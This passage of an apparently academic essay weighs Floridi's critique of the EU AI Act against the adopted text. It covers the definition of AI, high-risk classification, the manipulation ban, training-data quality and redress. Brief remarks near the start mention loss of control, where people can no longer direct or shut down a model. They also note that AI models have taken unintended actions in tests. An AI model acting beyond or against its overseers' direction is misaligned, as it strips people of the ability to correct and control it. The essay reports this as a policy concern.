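The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes into more detail. Companies must show that they comply with the Act, either by following this voluntary code or in some other adequate way. The code lists loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. The others are harmful manipulation, offensive cyber capabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.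 Signatories must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and reduce any risk that exceeds that level.

In his 2023 letter, Floridi wrote that "Existential risks can be left to Hollywood movies". The journal accepted the letter on 4 December, five days before the EU's negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act. Pagallo (2025), in *LLMs meet the AI Act*, takes a position between Floridi's and the alarm of some AI companies. He discusses the May 2023 statement in which business leaders and experts, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, warned of human extinction from AI. Pagallo thinks some of the risks are real but finds the source unconvincing at times, because OpenAI continued business as usual. This is a fair criticism of Altman's conduct, but it does not show that the warning was false.

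Pagallo also sees a drawback in rules for particular technologies, which legislators may have to revise too often. For example, they added the category of systemic risk to a proposal that was meant to be technology-neutral and future-proof. The rules on systemic risk could still support Floridi's view of responsibility, because Article 55 places every duty on the provider. But he was wrong to dismiss control problems along with conscious machines.

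### Human-defined objectives

Floridi's concern about science fiction also shaped his view of the Act's definition of AI, which he had not discussed in 2021. The Commission had defined an AI system as software that produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". US law used the same phrase, and President Biden repeated it in his 2023 executive order. Floridi called this agreement the Brussels-Washington consensus. He valued the phrase because it directs attention to the people behind the technology. If an AI system discriminates, for example, somebody chose its objective.

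In 2023, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definition of AI many governments follow, replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Parliament used the same new wording in its version of the Act, while the Council wrote only "objectives". Floridi called the OECD's change a mistake and suspected that the new distinction made no sense. He warned that removing "human-defined" allowed for scenarios in which AI systems had minds of their own and selfish objectives.

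He proposed a definition himself. The table compares it with the Commission's wording and with Article 3(1) of the adopted Act.

| | Proposal | Floridi's suggestion | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | Software made with listed techniques | Engineered system | Machine-based system |
| Objectives | Human-defined | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit |
| Learning | One of several possible techniques | Part of the definition | Possible after deployment, but not required |
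| What it influences | Environments | People and environments | Physical or virtual environments |

Floridi had criticised the restriction to software, which he feared would encourage manufacturers to make fridges and cars less intelligent to escape the law, and the European Parliament and Council dropped it. But they did the opposite of what he advised on objectives, and they added in recital 12 that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose in a specific context.

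The distinction makes more sense than Floridi allowed. Suppose an employer uses its past hiring decisions to train a program that finds good candidates. If managers used to favour men, the program may learn to favour them too, because the preference is implicit in the data even though nobody set it as an objective. Under the older wording, a provider could have argued that a system with such an objective fell outside the definition. The adopted wording rules out that argument, and the provider's duties do not depend on who chose the objective. Dropping "human-defined" can therefore make it easier to hold people responsible, which is what Floridi wanted.

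Floridi's own definition might also leave gaps. It includes learning from data and improving behaviour, so it could exclude systems that apply expert knowledge without learning. Recital 12 covers such systems if they draw inferences from that knowledge, but it does not cover programs that only follow rules written entirely by people.

An AI system's objective can differ from what its developers intended even if the system lacks the selfish mind that Floridi ridiculed. AI models have already taken unintended actions in tests, so problems of control are no longer purely speculative.

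## Risk, banned practices, data quality and redress

Floridi's most specific criticisms concern the meaning of "high-risk", the ban on manipulation, the standard for training data and the remedies for people whom AI harms. Two scholars of technology law, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, examined the same provisions in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) and were much harsher. They agreed with Floridi that it made sense to match rules to risk, but thought the proposal was a patchwork of older laws that might achieve little.

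### Two senses of "high risk"

Floridi argued that the proposal used the label "high-risk" for two kinds of danger. Some systems are high-risk because people depend on them and they might fail; his example was an autonomous driving system. Others are high-risk because people might use them unethically, as when police abuse live facial recognition.

Floridi thought the two dangers needed different responses. A useful system needs resilience, so that it keeps working when something goes wrong, while a harmful one needs resistance, which means keeping it out of use. Regulators who confuse the two might make a surveillance system more reliable when they should be stopping it. He added that this confusion would make conformity assessments harder. This is a fair point, because an assessor can measure how often a camera system misidentifies people but not whether police should be scanning a crowd.

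The distinction works well for harms but less well for sorting systems, because one system can cause both kinds.

| System | Possible harm if it fails | Possible harm if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | It hits a pedestrian | Its cameras record passers-by |
| Credit scoring | A reliable applicant is refused a loan | The lender repeats past discrimination more efficiently |
| Live facial recognition by police | Officers stop the wrong person | People stay away from demonstrations |

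Credit scoring is the hardest of the three to classify. In recital 58 of the adopted Act, the European Parliament and Council explain that it affects access to money, housing and electricity and may perpetuate discrimination. Like a hiring program trained on biased decisions, a credit program that accurately predicts a bank's past decisions will repeat any discrimination in them. Whether this counts as a failure of the program depends on what the bank should have designed it to do.

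In recital 32, the European Parliament and Council give two kinds of reason for restricting live facial recognition. Technical errors can lead to biased results, and the feeling of constant surveillance can discourage people from assembling. Better accuracy would reduce the bias but could make people feel more watched and less willing to assemble.

Floridi wrote that the proposal banned this use of facial recognition, but the ban had exceptions. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, member states could let police use it to search for particular victims of crime, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Article 5 of the adopted Act has similar exceptions. For suspects, the crime must now have a maximum sentence of at least four years and be on a list that includes murder, terrorism and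 drug trafficking. A country must first pass a law allowing police to use the technology, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also noticed that the proposal banned only the use of these systems, so EU companies could still sell them to oppressive governments. It did not ban identifying people afterwards from recorded footage either. Both gaps remain in the ban, although systems for analysing recorded footage count as high-risk.

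The adopted Act separates the two senses only partly:

- Article 6(1) covers safety components of products and products that are themselves AI systems, so it deals mainly with failure.
- Article 5 bans practices that are harmful even when the technology works, which is resistance in Floridi's sense.
- Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, mixes the two. It includes safety systems for the water supply, where the danger is a breakdown, but also software that monitors workers, where the danger may be that it works too well.

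The confusion could matter most in Annex III. Under Article 9, providers must consider risks to fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, so they cannot test only for breakdowns. But the duty covers only risks they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, even if a provider makes monitoring software accurate and secure, it cannot design away the fact that an employer is watching its staff.

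Self-driving cars are also a poor example, because most of the Act does not apply to them directly. Motor vehicles are in Section B of Annex I, which lists products with their own approval systems. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for those products. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in 2026 that the separate product laws would incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course". The resilience Floridi wanted for cars will therefore come mainly from vehicle law.

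The 2026 amendment made failure more central to the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, for example, a program that stops the doors from closing on passengers would qualify, but one that predicts demand to shorten waiting times normally would not. The amendment clarifies Floridi's first sense but not his second.

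### Systems below the high-risk level

Floridi thought it unclear how the lower levels of risk would work in practice and expected loopholes. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had almost the opposite complaint, that the boundary was too sharp, a "cliff edge" between some rules and practically none. They also warned that the Act could prevent member states from adding their own rules for the systems left with practically none.

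They had the better argument about the proposal. A stand-alone system was high-risk if its intended use was on the list, which left less doubt than Floridi suggested. But the legislators then added an exemption that makes his worry more relevant. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate job applications
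- improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a document
- checks earlier human decisions for patterns, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, without replacing proper human review
- prepares for an assessment, for instance by translating documents.

The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so software that ranks applicants by their predicted performance is still high-risk. Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, which is the kind of loophole Floridi feared. But they must document their reasons and register the system, so authorities can see who is using the exemption. Authorities can also overrule providers and fine those who misclassify a system to avoid the rules. The European Parliament and Council shortened the registration form in 2026 but rejected the idea of dropping registration, which they considered crucial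 for public accountability.

### The ban on manipulation

Floridi supported the aim of banning manipulative AI, but he feared that a "Draconian" reading of the ban's vague wording could outlaw harmless systems. He described the ban as covering AI that is intended to distort behaviour and would probably cause physical or psychological harm. By that description, a running app that urges people to train harder might be illegal, because some runners will injure themselves.

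The proposed ban was narrower than Floridi's description and would not have covered an ordinary running app. It applied only to systems that use subliminal techniques, which people do not consciously notice, or that exploit a group's vulnerability due to age or disability.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the ban would catch too little. It required an intention to distort behaviour, which few sellers would admit. It also required harm to an individual, although the harm from manipulation often builds up without any one serious event. They found the Commission's examples close to fantasy: an inaudible sound that keeps truck drivers at the wheel for longer than is safe, and a talking doll that encourages a child to try dangerous challenges. They added that EU consumer law already prohibited much of the same conduct.

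Floridi was right that terms such as "materially distort" are vague. But a system had to meet several conditions at once to be banned, so the proposal was more likely to leave out harmful systems than to cover harmless ones. The legislators widened the ban in most respects and narrowed it in others.

| | Proposal | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal | Subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
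| Vulnerability | Age or disability | Age, disability, or social or economic situation |
| Distorted behaviour | Must be the aim | Can be the aim or the effect |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Must be significant, but can be financial or build up over time |

Article 5(1)(a) bans subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques only if the system also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Under recital 29, the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy. Common and lawful commercial practices, including advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

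A chatbot that hides the cost of a loan from people in debt could now fall under the ban. The proposal probably would not have banned it, because the harm is financial and poverty did not count as a vulnerability.

The Commission's non-binding guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, address Floridi's fear more directly. They give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Its users may feel discomfort and stress as they quit, but the Commission does not consider this significant harm. The meaning of "significant" and "appreciably" can still be disputed, but these words make a Draconian reading much harder to defend.

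### The bans added in 2026

The European Parliament and Council used a different method for the 2026 bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The bans also cover video and audio.

A general image generator could produce such material even if its maker never wanted it to. The legislators therefore banned providers from supplying a system that is intended to produce the material. They also banned providers from supplying a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material from it without significant technical changes. Safeguards can include filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse and blocking certain outputs. Users break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the material.

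This approach closes a gap that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found in the manipulation ban, where a seller could avoid responsibility by offering a general tool and leaving customers to configure it for harm. It also combines Floridi's two responses by resisting apps made for "nudification" while letting general image generators stay on the market if they are resilient against misuse. It is still unclear which safeguards are adequate, because the legislators tied adequacy to the state of the art, which changes quickly.

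### Errors in training data

Recital 44 of the proposal called for data sets that were "sufficiently relevant, representative and free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. Floridi considered this desirable but too idealistic, because real data sets, including any public database, have mistakes and gaps. He suggested treating data as unacceptable only if its quality fell below minimum thresholds.

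Floridi's criticism depends on what "sufficiently" modifies. If it modifies only "relevant", the data must be completely free of errors. If it modifies the whole list, the data need only be sufficiently free of errors, and nobody knows how much is sufficient. Floridi assumed the first reading and thought the second would make the text too vague. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius took the second reading and found the requirement less demanding than it looked. The binding text supported Floridi's reading, since Article 10(3) of the proposal did not include "sufficiently".

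The legislators settled the wording in Article 10(3) of the adopted Act, which requires data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. This best-effort rule differs from both a requirement of perfection and Floridi's thresholds.

Suppose a company trains a diagnostic program on 10,000 X-rays, of which 300, or 3%, have the wrong label.

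- Under a perfection rule the data fails, and it would still fail with one wrong label.
- Under a threshold of 5% it passes. Under a threshold of 2% it fails until the company corrects at least 100 labels.
- Under a best-effort rule the answer depends on what the company could have done. If a second radiologist could easily have found most of the mistakes, the data fails. If only unusually difficult cases remain, it may pass.

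A threshold is easier to check, but it gives companies no reason to improve data that already passes. It can also hide where the errors are. If all 300 wrong labels belong to the 1,000 X-rays of older women, the error rate for that group is 30%, although the overall rate is still 3%. Article 10 addresses this by requiring providers to look for biases and to consider the people the system is meant to be used on.

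The best-effort rule has the opposite weakness. If 30% of the labels in the best available data are wrong, a company could still argue that it has done everything possible. Floridi's threshold would rule that data out. The two rules are compatible, and the strongest version of his proposal would combine them by setting a minimum that depends on the system's purpose and requiring companies to do better where possible.

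The Act does use thresholds elsewhere. Article 9(8) requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A system trained on very poor data might fail such a test, but the thresholds measure the system's performance rather than the quality of its data. The test could also miss mistakes in the training data if the testing data contains the same ones.

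Technical standards could also supply numbers for data quality. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected the private European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to do most of the real rule-making, because following their standards is cheaper and safer for companies than interpreting the law themselves. They saw this as a problem because deciding how many errors are acceptable is partly a decision about rights. These bodies have no experience with rights, and consumer groups have little say in their decisions.

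### Complaints, explanations and compensation

Floridi thought the proposal should do "much more" to protect consumers and provide redress for harm. He cited a recommendation that he and others made in 2018 for AI4People, a European project on AI ethics, to develop a process or mechanism "to remedy or compensate for a wrong". He expected this part of the proposal to improve.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius agreed, noting that the proposal gave people affected by AI no right to complain to the supervising authority or to sue a company for breaking the Act. Only those with duties under the Act could challenge an authority's decisions, so nobody else could challenge weak enforcement. The Commission expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 extra full-time staff for enforcement, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called "dangerously optimistic".

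Their analysis also weakens one of Floridi's favourable points. He wrote that people could rely on the Act's individual rights in national courts if those rights were clear and unconditional. EU regulations generally work this way, but the proposal gave affected people hardly any rights to rely on.

The legislators added two forms of redress. One is Article 85, under which anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act can complain to the supervising authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but unlike the GDPR, Article 85 does not entitle the person to a decision or to a court's review of one.

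Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover critical infrastructure and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The rules that classify these systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so people probably cannot make much use of the right before then.

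Neither article provides compensation. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. The directive would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, to presume that a company's fault had caused the AI output behind the harm. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

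The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, fills part of the gap. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Courts can order disclosure of evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

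The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program could claim against its manufacturer. An applicant refused a loan because of a biased credit score could ask the bank for an explanation and complain to an authority, but for compensation she would have to rely on discrimination law, data protection law or national liability rules instead. Redress is now much stronger for physical harm from systems that fail than for harm to rights from systems that should not have been deployed.
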